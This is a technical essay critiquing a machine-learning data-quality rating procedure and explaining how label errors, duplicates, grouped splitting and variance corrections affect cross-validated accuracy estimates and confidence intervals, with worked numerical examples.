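On these three datasets, damaged test inputs didn't change the overall pattern of results. Both sets of curves are averages of 30 rounds, so the experiment doesn't show that 30 splits are better than one. The paper gives a sensible reason for repeating the sampling, which is to lower the chance of an unreliable test set, but it doesn't report how much the 30 rounds differed. One split might have produced much the same curves. And since averaging leaves the expected score unchanged, more rounds could not remove any gap between the two sets of curves that the damaged test data had caused.

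The errors were also scattered uniformly, so every split got nearly the same share and averaging had little variation to even out. Breast Cancer has 569 records with 31 values each, so a test set of 114 records has about 3,500 values. If 10% of all values are missing at random, the share missing from the test set typically differs from 10% by less than half a percentage point. Real damage often affects whole records, as when a sensor fails for a day. If the same number of values were missing because 10% of the records had lost all of theirs, the typical difference would be about 2.5 points, so one split could have noticeably less missing data than another.

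Adding partial duplicates to the whole pool before the random splits must have caused leakage between the training and test sets, which may have hidden any harm the duplicates did. The paper attributes the steady curves to duplication losing no information, but its experiment can't distinguish that explanation from leakage.

Finally, Jouseau and colleagues compared the curves by eye. Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, used a stricter design for a related question. Maurino also ran 30 repetitions, each with its own split, but kept that split fixed while increasingly damaging only the training data. Every score on damaged data therefore had a matching score on clean data, so Maurino could test whether the differences were more than chance. In a dataset of 12,330 online shopping sessions, only 44 of 728 combinations of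 classifier, error type and affected columns showed a statistically significant change that also averaged more than 5% of the original performance. Jouseau and colleagues could have used the same splits for both sets of curves and reported the paired difference with a margin of error.

Of Maurino's 44 cases, 34 involved the same classifier, which suggests that an average over many classifiers can hide large differences between them. Jouseau and colleagues' own results also suggest this. Heart Disease scores 0.42 with all 12 classifiers, but 0.34 with AdaBoost alone and 0.62, a bad rating, with nearest neighbours alone. Someone who already knows which classifier they will use would learn more from that classifier's score than from the average.

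### Wrong labels

Jouseau and colleagues added no errors that change a label, so their experiment doesn't test the procedure on wrong labels. In the running example, if the 100 wrong labels are independent errors, observed accuracy is 82% and $q_1$ is 0.36, which is medium. The classifier's true accuracy of 90% would give 0.20, which is good, so the procedure is too harsh in this case.

The procedure is too lenient if the errors follow a pattern that the classifier learns. In that version of the example, the observed accuracy was 95.5%, which gives a $q_1$ of 0.09, better than the score for undamaged Iris. The true accuracy of 85.5% would give 0.29. Averaging over thirty splits would produce the same overly favorable result, and $q_2$ isn't designed to correct it, because $q_2$ measures the effect of new errors in the inputs.

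In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) randomly replaced labels with wrong ones in the training data, the test data, or both. They used three datasets, which covered bank credit, contraception and telephone customers. They trained five kinds of classifier and averaged the results of five runs. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right.

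When both the training and test data had wrong labels, the scores at first behaved much as they did when only the training data had them. This agrees with what Jouseau and colleagues saw for damaged inputs. But once the share of wrong labels passed $1/c$, or half with two classes, the scores began to rise again. With two classes, this happens because a classifier trained on mostly wrong labels learns to give the wrong answer, which usually matches the test label. If 80% of the labels are wrong and the classifier's true accuracy is 10%, its observed accuracy is $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 74\%$.

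Few real pools have that many wrong labels, but smaller shares also matter. When Budach and colleagues put wrong labels only in the test data, a label error rate of 20% lowered the same classifiers' F1 scores by up to about 10%. The two-class formula for independent errors predicts a similar loss for a classifier with 75% accuracy, which would measure 65%. This 10-point loss adds 0.20 to $q_1$, enough to move many datasets into a worse category.

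### The wider test of the ratings

Jouseau and colleagues then tested whether the ratings matched their expectations. They made 30 lightly damaged versions of the five datasets in the table, each with 5% or 10% of one error type. They expected these versions and the five originals to be rated good or medium, and 33 of the 35 were. They also made 50 heavily damaged versions, with 30 to 50% missing values or outliers, and expected all 50 to be rated bad, but only 37 were.

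The two lightly damaged datasets with bad ratings were Spambase and Statlog with 10% missing values. Spambase's mean accuracy had fallen from 90% to 56%, so the authors decided its bad rating was right. Of the 13 heavily damaged datasets that got medium ratings, nine were versions of Abalone, on which mean accuracy had stayed above 75%. The authors wrote that their "own interpretation of quality was wrong" for these nine. They also found reasons to accept the medium ratings of the other four, which were versions of Spambase and Dry Beans.

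These explanations are plausible, but they were sought only where the rating and the expectation disagreed. If every disagreement is blamed on a mistaken expectation, the test can't count against the method. Without the explanations, 70 of the 85 ratings (82%) were as expected, close to the 83% that Jouseau and colleagues gave in their slides.

Even that agreement is partly built in, because $q_1$ is rescaled accuracy, and mean accuracy was one of the seven characteristics used to judge the quality of the original datasets. Spambase was expected to be good partly because its accuracy was high, and the other four were expected to be medium mainly because theirs was lower.

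The results for $q_2$ are more encouraging. Spambase had the highest $q_2$ of the five datasets, 0.29, and its accuracy collapsed when 10% of its values were missing. Abalone had the lowest, 0.02, and withstood far more damage than expected. In these two cases $q_2$ indicated robustness better than accuracy did, since Spambase was the more accurate of the two.

### Stated limits and the later version

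The paper lists eight threats to the validity of its study. Four are internal: the software implementations of the classifiers, their settings, the small number of datasets used in the test of untrusted data, and the small number used to set the rating limits. The other four concern how well the results generalize: the choice of datasets, the choice of classifiers, the way errors were generated, and the separate study of each error type. The paper presents uniform random errors as a way to reduce the threat from error generation. But they weaken the study as a test of whether repeated splitting helps, because they make the splits so alike.

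The 2024 conference version by Jouseau and colleagues keeps the 30 resamplings but refers readers to the longer 2023 paper for the experiment that supports them. The later extension covers 210 datasets and adds a second score based on F1, which is more sensitive to rare classes. Jouseau and colleagues compared the ratings for 105 of these datasets with their own estimates and reported 95% agreement, counting a dataset as correct if either score gave the expected rating. The accuracy score alone was right for 87% and the F1 score alone for 81%.

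Some of the expected ratings also changed. The 2023 version gave "bad" as the expected rating for Abalone with 30% or 35% missing values or outliers, but the procedure rated it "medium". The later version gives "medium" as the expected rating, so the higher agreement is not independent evidence for the method.

The extension compares trusted test sets with 30 resamplings more directly. It calculates the score both ways for the five datasets and their damaged versions, then subtracts one score from the other. The average difference was close to 0 for each error type, though the two scores differed for some datasets, mainly because of a few unusual test sets among the 30. Even a small difference can change the category when a score is near one of the rating limits. The extension concludes that a trusted test set gives better results whenever one is available.

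This comparison again includes no wrong labels and no single-split scores. No other research group appears to have published a test of the procedure. In its plans for future work, the paper says that resampling "may not always be optimal" and mentions other ways of building or improving test sets.

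## What averaging over random splits removes and what it leaves

Jouseau and colleagues used 30 random splits to lower the chance of an unreliable test set. Averaging protects against an unlucky draw, but it has no effect on the drop in score caused by wrong labels in the pool. In the running example, the random draw typically changes the score by two or three points, while the wrong labels lower it by eight.

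### Luck in the draw

The pool has 1,000 examples, 100 of them mislabeled, and each test set takes 200 at random. The number of wrong labels in a test set, $W$, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws from a finite collection without replacement. If a pool of $N$ examples contains $M$ wrong labels and the test set takes $n$ examples, then

$$E[W] = n\frac{M}{N} = 20, \qquad \text{Var}(W) = n\,\frac{M}{N}\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)\frac{N-n}{N-1} \approx 14.4.$$

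The standard deviation is the square root of 14.4, or 3.8. About 95% of test sets have between 13 and 27 wrong labels.

If the label errors are independent, the classifier agrees with 90% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones. Replacing one correctly labeled test example with a mislabeled one therefore lowers the expected number of agreements by 0.8 out of 200, or 0.4 percentage points. A test set with 13 wrong labels gives an average score of 84.8%, and one with 27 gives 79.2%. The standard deviation of 3.8 wrong labels produces a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points in the score.

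Averaging 30 independent splits divides this variation by the square root of 30, about 5.5, and leaves 0.3 points.

| Splits averaged | Expected score | Gap from the true 90% | Typical variation due to the number of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 8 points too low | 1.5 points |
| 30 | 82% | 8 points too low | 0.3 points |
| Unlimited | 82% | 8 points too low | 0 |

A single pass of five-fold cross-validation would remove this variation, because its five test sets together contain all 100 wrong labels, but its expected score would also be 82%.

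### Why the variance has a floor

Test sets also differ in how many hard examples they contain, so the whole variance of the score is larger than the part due to wrong labels. Let $s^2$ be the variance of one split's score and $c$ the covariance between the scores of two splits, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The variance of an average of $K$ scores combines $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances, all divided by $K^2$:

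$$\text{Var}(\bar{A}) = \frac{s^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,c.$$

Nadeau and Bengio derived this result for repeated random splits in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. As $K$ grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second rises from zero at $K = 1$ towards $c$, so the variance of the average cannot fall below $c$.

The covariance is positive because the splits reuse the same examples. In the running example, two test sets share 40 examples on average, and two training sets share 640. If the pool contains unusually many easy examples, the scores of all the splits tend to be too high.

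O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, separate the two sources of variation with the law of total variance. If $D$ is the pool, then

$$\text{Var}(\bar{A}) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(E[\bar{A} \mid D]\big)}_{\text{sampling variance}} + \underbrace{E_D\big(\text{Var}[\bar{A} \mid D]\big)}_{\text{split noise}} = c + \frac{s^2 - c}{K}.$$

In the first term, $E[\bar{A} \mid D]$ is the average score over every possible split of one pool, and its variance across pools is the sampling variance. The second term comes from variation among splits of the same pool. With the pool fixed, random splits are independent draws, so this term falls in proportion to $1/K$. Two splits can therefore be correlated only through the pool they share, which is why $c$ equals the sampling variance.

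To put numbers on this, suppose that retraining never changes which examples the classifier gets wrong. Averaging over every split then amounts to scoring all 1,000 examples once, so the floor is the standard error of a test on 1,000 examples:

$$\sqrt{c} = \sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{1000}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{200}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}.$$

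The standard deviation of the score is 2.7 points for one split, 1.3 for the average of 30, and 1.2 for unlimited splits. In practice, retraining changes some of the mistakes, so the real values depend on the classifier. Estimating them from the data is a separate problem, because we can't tell from one pool's scores how much another pool's would have differed.

Averaging over thirty splits thus removes nearly all the variation that averaging can remove, but it reduces the total error only slightly. When the variance is combined with the 8-point bias, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 8.4 points for one split and 8.1 for thirty.

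### Why the expected score does not move

Every random split follows the same rule and uses the same pool, so every split has the same expected score. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the scores are correlated:

$$E[\bar{A}] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}E[\hat{A}_k] = E[\hat{A}_1] = O.$$

Here $O$ is the observed accuracy. The calculation does not use the correct classes, so more splits can only give a more precise estimate of agreement with labels like those in the pool.

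Textbooks correctly call repeated random splitting unbiased, but the term is easy to misread. Eve and colleagues give the standard result that the average is unbiased for any number of splits. This average estimates performance on new examples from the same source as the pool, labeled in the same way. If that source mislabels one example in ten, the average is an unbiased estimate of performance on a test set where one label in ten is wrong.

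Eve and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that when labels come from rough rules or non-expert annotators and are systematically wrong, "the estimand shifts from the oracle risk to agreement with the labelling function". The estimand is the quantity a method is meant to estimate, and the oracle risk is the average error on all future data. They leave this setting to future work, so their finding that more splits make a score considerably more precise doesn't show how close the score is to true accuracy with such labels.

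They treat independent noise differently, as part of the task. Their simulations add it to the values that the models have to predict, so the estimand stays the same. That makes sense if the noise will also be present in the outcomes that matter later. But when the noise comes from a clerk's typing errors, a user wants the correct class. For that user, independent label errors also bias the score, by the 8 points in the table.

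Systematic errors can make a wrong score vary less from split to split, so close agreement among 30 splits is not evidence that the labels are correct. In the version of the running example where the classifier learns the labeller's mistakes, it agrees with every wrong label and with 95% of the right ones. An extra wrong label in the test set then raises the score by only 0.025 points, so the split-to-split variation of 3.8 wrong labels moves the score by 0.1 points. Counting all sources of split noise, one split's score varies by about 1.3 points, compared with 2.4 when the errors are independent. But the average is 95.5%, which is 10 points above the true accuracy.

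Collecting more data of the same quality wouldn't remove the bias either. *UniCode* (2025), a paper on testing models that write code, gives a milder example in which 6% of the test tasks are faulty. A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks and passes half of the faulty ones scores 78.2%, which is 1.8 points too low. With 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 8.1 points, so the bias hardly matters. Beyond about 2,000 tasks, the bias is larger than the margin. *UniCode* recommends subtracting the bias, or at least bounding it, and considers scores trustworthy if this is done. But that requires estimating how many tasks are faulty and how the model does on them, and repeated splitting doesn't provide either estimate.

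### Duplicates and grouped splitting

Duplicates also bias nearly every random split by a similar amount. Suppose all the labels in the pool are correct, but 350 of the 1,000 examples form 175 identical pairs. On average, 56 of the 200 test examples (28%) have their twin in the training set. If the classifier is right on 90% of new examples and on every copied one, it scores 92.8% on average, which is 2.8 points too high. This excess varies by only about 0.3 points between splits, and the chance that a random split separates no pair is practically zero. Averaging reduces that variation but leaves the excess. The nearly equal overlaps that Larson and Leach found in the two held-out sets of RVL-CDIP are consistent with this calculation.

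Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) argue in *Model validation in machine learning* that a classifier meant to work on new people should not be tested on people it has already seen. This can happen when random splits put related records, such as several brain recordings from one person, in both the training and test sets. In that case, they write, repetition "reduces partition variation around an invalid target".

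Grouped splitting fixes this. The builder gives each set of related records a group number, then randomly assigns whole groups to the training or test side. Copies the builder has made, such as rotated versions of a photograph, go in the same group as the original. Since no group has members on both sides, the classifier can't get a test example right by memorizing a related training record. The builder can still repeat the random assignment and average the results.

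In large image collections, grouping copies on the same side of the split can remove most of the overlap between training and test sets. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) assembles photographs of data-center hardware, many of them copied from one shop's website to another. A random split would leave 75% of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set, while the grouped split leaves none that the grouping method can detect. In a collection of shop products scraped from the web, *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) found that splitting by filename gave 60.5% of test images a pixel-identical twin in the training set. After grouping, a search with a looser definition of similarity found near-copies for at most 0.9%. This 0.9% figure is more informative about grouping than the first paper's result, because it comes from looking for copies that the grouping had missed.

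Both projects compared images by short fingerprints and had to decide how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A strict limit misses cropped or recompressed copies, while a loose one can merge unrelated pictures, especially if the software chains matches, grouping A with C because both resemble B. An early version of *E-Waste-Bench* chained matches and put 76,558 product shots with white backgrounds into one group. The final version requires every image to be close to the central image of its group.

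*E-Waste-Bench* also tests how leakage and wrong labels combine. Software labeled the training images, and people labeled the test images. The researchers kept the test set fixed and put the near-duplicates back into the training set, so that 37% of test images had one there. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points when measured against the human labels, but by 3.0 points when measured against the software's labels for the same images, because a classifier that remembers a duplicate repeats its label, right or wrong. Here leakage raised observed accuracy but barely changed true accuracy. The human labels are not perfect either, and the annotators had seen the software's suggestions, but seeing them would if anything make the two results more alike.

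The size of the effect also depends on the classifier. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) compared ordinary and grouped splits for models that sort purchase records into categories. On one dataset, grouping lowered the score of a fine-tuned language model by 3.4 points and that of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answer of the most similar training record, by 8.6. No standard correction for leakage could therefore repair a score afterwards. *Beyond IID* (2026) reports an extreme case, a dataset about musk molecules in which many records describe the same molecule. Almost every model reached an error close to zero on random splits, but the task was no longer trivial when each molecule's records were kept on the same side of the split.

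Which records count as related depends on where the classifier will be used. *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) tried successively stricter groupings on an archive of 23,620 experimental solar cells. Under a random split, 56.9% of test devices had a duplicate in the training set. Grouping the duplicates removed that overlap, but 74.9% of test devices still came from a publication that had other devices in training. With whole publications kept together, 93.0% still shared an institution with a training device, and only grouping by institution removed that link. Grouping by institution is necessary for predicting a new laboratory's results, but not for predicting further devices from known laboratories.

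Known groups may also be incomplete. *bioLeak* (2026) tested models of gene activity with whole studies held out, and a duplicate search still reported 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples. The pairs probably came from patients whose samples appeared in more than one study, so grouping by study alone wouldn't have kept them together.

Grouping stops a classifier from gaining credit by recalling a near-copy's wrong label, but it doesn't correct the labels. A mistake that a labeller makes habitually across many groups still appears in both the training and test sets, however the groups are split. The running example has no duplicates, so a grouped split is the same as an ordinary one, and the expected score is still 82%.

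### Clusters of bad records

Bad records often come in clusters, as when one labeller misunderstands the instructions for a day. An ordinary random split scatters such a cluster between the training and test sets, so even if the 100 wrong labels all come from one day, the number in the test set follows the same hypergeometric distribution, with a standard deviation of 3.8. A test set is more likely to miss a small cluster entirely. With only ten bad records in the pool, about one test set in nine contains none of them.

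The danger to a single split is much greater when the cluster stays in one piece. This happens if the builder takes the last 200 rows of an unshuffled file as the test set, or uses grouped splitting and the cluster lies within one group. Suppose the pool consists of ten daily batches of 100, and on one day the labeller swapped the two classes, so that all 100 labels are wrong. Each split tests on two whole batches. The bad batch is in the test set one time in five, and the classifier, still right 90% of the time, then scores 50%. In the other four cases it scores 90%. The expected score is

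$$0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 90\% = 82\%,$$

exactly as before, but the standard deviation due to wrong labels is now 16 points instead of 1.5. Averaging 30 splits reduces it to 2.9 points. The typical error, bias included, falls from 17.9 points to 8.5, a far larger improvement than when the wrong labels were scattered.

However, averaging replaces a small risk of a very low score with a near certainty of one that is several points too low. Four out of five single splits would have given the correct 90%, because the bad batch was in the training set, where by assumption it did no harm. The individual scores are worth keeping, since a gap between 50% and 90% would prompt most people to inspect the batches.

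Groups also limit how much evidence a pool contains. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would be equally informative:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (m - 1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the average number of records per group and $\rho$ the correlation between records in the same group. For 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, with 20 segments each and a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is about 48. An ordinary split treats the 600 segments as if they were independent and can produce very similar scores every time. A grouped split tests on a handful of people at once, so its scores vary more, and averaging over many such splits is worth the computing time. Reducing the sampling variance would take recordings from more people.

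## How uncertain the averaged score is

The usual standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the values divided by the square root of their number. This formula is misleading for repeated splits because running more of them can make the result as small as we like, without collecting any new examples. If the scores from 30 splits have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the formula gives $3/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.55$ points. With 3,000 splits and the same standard deviation, it gives about 0.05.

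The formula assumes independent values, and scores from splits of one pool are independent only if we treat the pool as fixed. It therefore measures how far the average of these 30 scores is likely to be from the average over every possible split of the same pool. That helps us decide whether to run more splits, but it leaves out the sampling variance, which more splits can't reduce. In the running example, a single split's score varies by about 2.4 points around the pool's average, so the formula gives 0.44 points for 30 splits. The pool has 1,000 examples, and a test would need 7,500 independent examples to be that precise.

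### The Nadeau and Bengio correction

In 1999 Nadeau and Bengio pointed out that most significance tests in machine learning papers ignored the variation due to the choice of training set. For repeated random splits, the correction that now goes by their names is

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}(\bar{A}) = s^2\left(\frac{1}{S} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of splits. Here $s^2$ is the sample variance of the scores from one pool, not the full variance of a single split's score, as it was in the previous section.

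The first term is the ordinary formula. The second stands in for the sampling variance $c$, which we can't measure directly from one pool's scores. If we knew the correlation $\rho$ between the scores of two splits, we could calculate $c$ from the spread as $c = s^2\rho/(1-\rho)$. Nadeau and Bengio set $\rho$ equal to the share of the pool used for testing. For an 80/20 split, $\rho$ is 0.2, so $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is $0.2/0.8$, the ratio of test size to training size. This choice is reasonable because two random test sets of 200 from a pool of 1,000 share a fifth of their examples on average.

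For 30 splits at 80/20 whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the corrected standard error is $\sqrt{9 \times (1/30 + 1/4)} \approx 1.6$ points, nearly three times the uncorrected figure.

| Number of splits | Uncorrected standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 points | 1.8 points |
| 30 | 0.55 points | 1.6 points |
| 300 | 0.17 points | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 points |

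The guess about the correlation isn't always right. O'Connell and Speiser start from the fact that each example affects the average score in two ways, through its own result when it is in a test set and through the classifiers that it helps to train. Let $\sigma_T^2$ be the variance of the training effect from one example to another, $\gamma$ the covariance between the two effects, and $p$ and $q$ the shares of the pool used for training and testing. They show that, apart from terms that become negligible in large pools, the correction is exact if and only if

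$$2p\gamma = (q - p)\,\sigma_T^2.$$

Both sides approach zero when the builder scores a model by the same smooth loss it was fitted to minimise, as with logistic regression scored by log-loss. Accuracy is not a smooth loss, because it only counts right and wrong answers, so this guarantee doesn't cover it and the correction can err in either direction. With an 80/20 split, the correction is exact when $\gamma = -0.375\,\sigma_T^2$. The corrected standard error is too small if $\gamma$ is above that value and too large if it is below. Independent label errors probably raise $\gamma$, since a mislabeled example usually counts as a mistake in testing and does a little harm in training. In a pool with many such errors, the corrected standard error therefore seems more likely to be too small.

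In the running example, retraining changes nothing, so both sides are zero, and the correction converts the spread of 2.4 points into the right standard error of 1.3 points.

### Why one run of K-fold is not enough

K-fold cross-validation tests every example once, so the builder can compute an even simpler standard error by treating the 1,000 test results as independent and applying the binomial formula. This gives 1.2 points in the running example. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, show that a standard error computed this way can be much too small. They simulated pools of 90 examples with 1,000 features each, only four of which mattered, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero. Intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor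 of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

The test results are correlated because the classifiers behind them share training data, and because an example tested in one fold helps to train the classifiers for the others. Three numbers describe the whole pattern: the variance $a_1$ of a single result, the covariance $a_2$ of two results from the same fold, and the covariance $a_3$ of two results from different folds. If each fold has $m$ examples, the variance of the average over all $n$ is

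$$\text{Var}(\bar{A}) = \frac{a_1 + (m-1)\,a_2 + (n-m)\,a_3}{n}.$$

The simple formula keeps only the $a_1$ term and omits the covariances. Even tiny covariances can matter, because a pool of 1,000 examples has 499,500 pairs, and a correlation of 0.001 in every pair would double the variance. In a simulation by O'Connell and Speiser that scored predicted probabilities by their squared error, the omitted covariances made up 45% of the leading term of the variance. Leaving them out would make the standard error about a quarter too small.

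It would be natural to estimate $a_2$ and $a_3$ from the results themselves, but Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator based on one run can be unbiased for every distribution of the data. The difficulty comes down to counting unknowns. A variance estimate is built from products of results, and one run offers three kinds: a result times itself, times another from its own fold, and times one from a different fold. If $\mu$ is the expected value of a result, the averages of these products have expected values

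$$a_1 + \mu^2, \qquad a_2 + \mu^2, \qquad a_3 + \mu^2.$$

To be right on average for every distribution, the estimator must give these averages the same weights that $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ have in the variance formula. Those weights add up to 1, so the estimate is too high by $\mu^2$ on average, and any other weights that remove this excess get the covariances wrong. So if a run produces many correct answers, we can't tell from its results alone whether the procedure is good or all the classifiers benefited from the same lucky pool.

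The theorem still allows a biased estimator that is close enough to be useful, or one that is accurate for a narrower class of problems. It also doesn't apply to methods that run cross-validation more than once.

### Which classifier the average describes

After cross-validation, a builder normally trains a final classifier on the whole pool and uses it. Bates and colleagues prove that, for least squares, the averaged score estimates the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population better than it estimates the error of the final model.

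Least squares fits a linear formula to numerical outcomes by minimizing the sum of squared errors. The theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear and that the noise is normally distributed with constant variance. Under those conditions, the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted line, while the fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients. Classical theory shows that residuals and coefficients are independent once the inputs are fixed, so the estimate carries no information about whether this model turned out better or worse than usual. Replacing every outcome in the pool with a fresh one and cross-validating on the new data would give an equally good estimate of the original model's error.

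The difference between the deployed model's error and the average error matters most when the number of features is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples. If the number of features stays fixed while the pool grows, this difference soon becomes negligible compared with the uncertainty of the estimate. The theorem doesn't cover classifiers, but in simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a weak correlation between the estimate and the fitted model's own error, and the estimate was only slightly more precise for the average error. Their results were similar for a single train/test split followed by retraining on all the data, so avoiding cross-validation doesn't avoid the problem.

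### Nested cross-validation

To get a better standard error, Bates and colleagues check cross-validation against data that it hasn't used. Their method, nested cross-validation, works as follows:

1. Divide the pool into $K$ folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining folds to get an estimated error rate.
3. Train one model on all the remaining folds and measure its error rate on the fold set aside.
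4. Square the difference between the two error rates.
5. Subtract the variance that the error rate in step 3 has simply because one fold is a small test set.
6. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions of the pool, and average the results.

The average estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation. Its square root, after a small adjustment for sample size, serves as the standard error. Suppose each fold in the running example has 100 examples. With an observed accuracy of 82%, the variance of a score on one fold is about 14.8 squared points. If the squared differences average 16.4, the remainder is 1.6, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. The remainder is a small difference between two larger, noisy numbers, so estimating it well takes many repetitions. Bates and colleagues used 200 random splits and about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation.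 This took about ten seconds on a personal computer for their logistic regression with 90 examples, but it would be infeasible for a large neural network.

The method targets the error of the model fitted to the data at hand, even though cross-validation is better at estimating the average error across training sets. Bates and colleagues say they chose this target because they know how to estimate the mean squared error for it, but not for the average error.

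They tested the intervals on simulated data and on real records, including radar measurements of Manitoba fields, which a classifier had to label as corn or oats. They repeatedly drew small pools from the crop records and used the many remaining records to find the fitted model's error rate. The table shows how often intervals with a nominal miss rate of 10% failed to contain the error rate of the model fitted to the whole pool.

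| Data | Usual cross-validation interval | Nested cross-validation | Single 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 100 examples, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 13% |
| Simulated, 90 examples, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 16% |
| Crop records, 50 examples | 14% | 8% | 35% |
| Crop records, 100 examples | 12% | 9% | 19% |

In these four cases the nested intervals were 1.2 to 1.5 times as wide as the usual ones. Intervals from a single split were about twice as wide and still missed more often than the nested ones, much more often on the crop records, where the test sets had only 10 or 20 examples. An older method, also proposed by Nadeau and Bengio, runs cross-validation separately in two halves of the data. Bates and colleagues think its standard errors are usually much too large, because each model trains on less than half the pool.

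The usual interval improves as the pool grows. For least squares with 20 features, its coverage was poor until the pool had about 400 examples. Bates and colleagues expect it to do better with more examples per feature and with fitting methods that penalize large coefficients more heavily. A pool of 1,000 examples with a few features may not need the nested procedure, though Bates and colleagues do not settle exactly when it is necessary.

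### Intervals for the fitted models, and the bootstrap

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, choose a target that makes the problem easier. Their intervals are for the average error of the $K$ models fitted during cross-validation, not for the final model or for models trained on other pools. If a lucky pool makes all $K$ models better than usual, the score rises, but so does the target, and the shared luck largely cancels. The interval is

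$$\bar{A} \pm z\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\hat{\sigma}^2$ estimates the variance of a single test result and $z$ is 1.96 for 95%. In the running example it runs from 79.6% to 84.4%. This is in effect the simple interval that failed in the simulations of Bates and colleagues, but there it had to contain a different quantity.

The guarantee holds in the limit of large pools, for independent examples and a stable learning method. Roughly, a method is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes which test examples are harder for the model than others. A change that affects all test examples equally doesn't count. For ten-fold cross-validation, a weaker condition is enough. Bayle and colleagues list nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and ensembles among those that can qualify. Their result also covers leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each test set is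 a single example. Other interval methods give guarantees for finite pools, but their intervals can be much wider. In one of Bayle and colleagues' regression experiments, the narrowest of these intervals was 91 times as wide as the widest from their own method.

A small pool may not be close enough to the limit, and Bates and colleagues doubt that the stability conditions always hold with few examples or many features. The target is also awkward in practice because it concerns the $K$ models, which builders usually discard once they have the score.

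Someone who wants the average over other pools can bootstrap the whole procedure, which means imitating the drawing of new pools by altering the existing one. O'Connell and Speiser discuss a 2025 version by Cai and colleagues, who repeatedly give the examples random weights and redo all the splitting and training on the reweighted pool. A statistical model separates the variation between reweighted pools from the split noise within each. The variation between pools estimates the sampling variance, including the effect of retraining. Random weights avoid putting copies of the same example in both the training and test sets, as drawing examples with replacement before splitting would.

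The weighted bootstrap works only if the learning method responds to weights much as it would to new data, and if the effects of individual examples on the score are roughly additive. It also removes the split noise, so a builder who has run only a few splits must add that noise back. Its own random error becomes small only after thousands of model fits. O'Connell and Speiser suggest instead estimating the population, drawing whole new datasets from that estimate, and rerunning the procedure on each. This reproduces every source of variance, but its accuracy depends on how closely the estimated population resembles the real one.

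### Intervals around observed accuracy

All these methods count an error when the prediction disagrees with the recorded outcome, and draw future examples from the same source as the pool, wrong labels included. In the crop experiment, Bates and colleagues deliberately added label noise so that even the best possible classifier would have an error rate of about 5%. In measuring coverage, they counted an interval as a success if it contained the rate of disagreement with the noisy labels.

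With a standard error of 1.3 points, the 95% interval in the running example runs from 79.5% to 84.5%. This is a valid interval for the observed accuracy of 82%, but excludes the true accuracy of 90% by more than five points. If the classifier learns the labeller's mistakes, the interval is narrower, from 94.1% to 96.9%, but the true accuracy is 85.5%.

If the label errors are independent and the builder knows that exactly 10% of the labels are wrong, the builder can apply the correction $A = (O - e)/(1 - 2e)$ to both ends of the first interval. The corrected interval, 86.8% to 93.2%, contains the true 90% and is a quarter wider than the original. But if the builder believes that only 5% of the labels are wrong, the corrected interval is 82.7% to 88.4%, which again excludes the true 90%.

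## Whether flawed labels still rank classifiers correctly

Scores that are eight points too low may still show which of two classifiers is better, just as a bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too heavy still shows which of two people weighs more. Wrong labels can preserve or reverse the ranking, depending on which examples are mislabeled.

### Errors that fall at random

With two classes and independent label errors, the formula for observed accuracy can be rearranged as $O = e + (1-2e)A$. For two classifiers tested on the same labels, the $e$ cancels:

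$$O_1 - O_2 = (1-2e)(A_1 - A_2).$$

With two classes, wrong labels shrink the gap between two classifiers' measured accuracies, but the better classifier still scores higher on average as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If 10% are wrong, classifiers with true accuracies of 90% and 87% score 82% and 79.6% on average, so a gap of 3 points becomes 2.4. With $c$ classes, if a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other classes, the gap is multiplied by $1 - ec/(c-1)$, which is 0.89 for ten classes with 10% of labels wrong.

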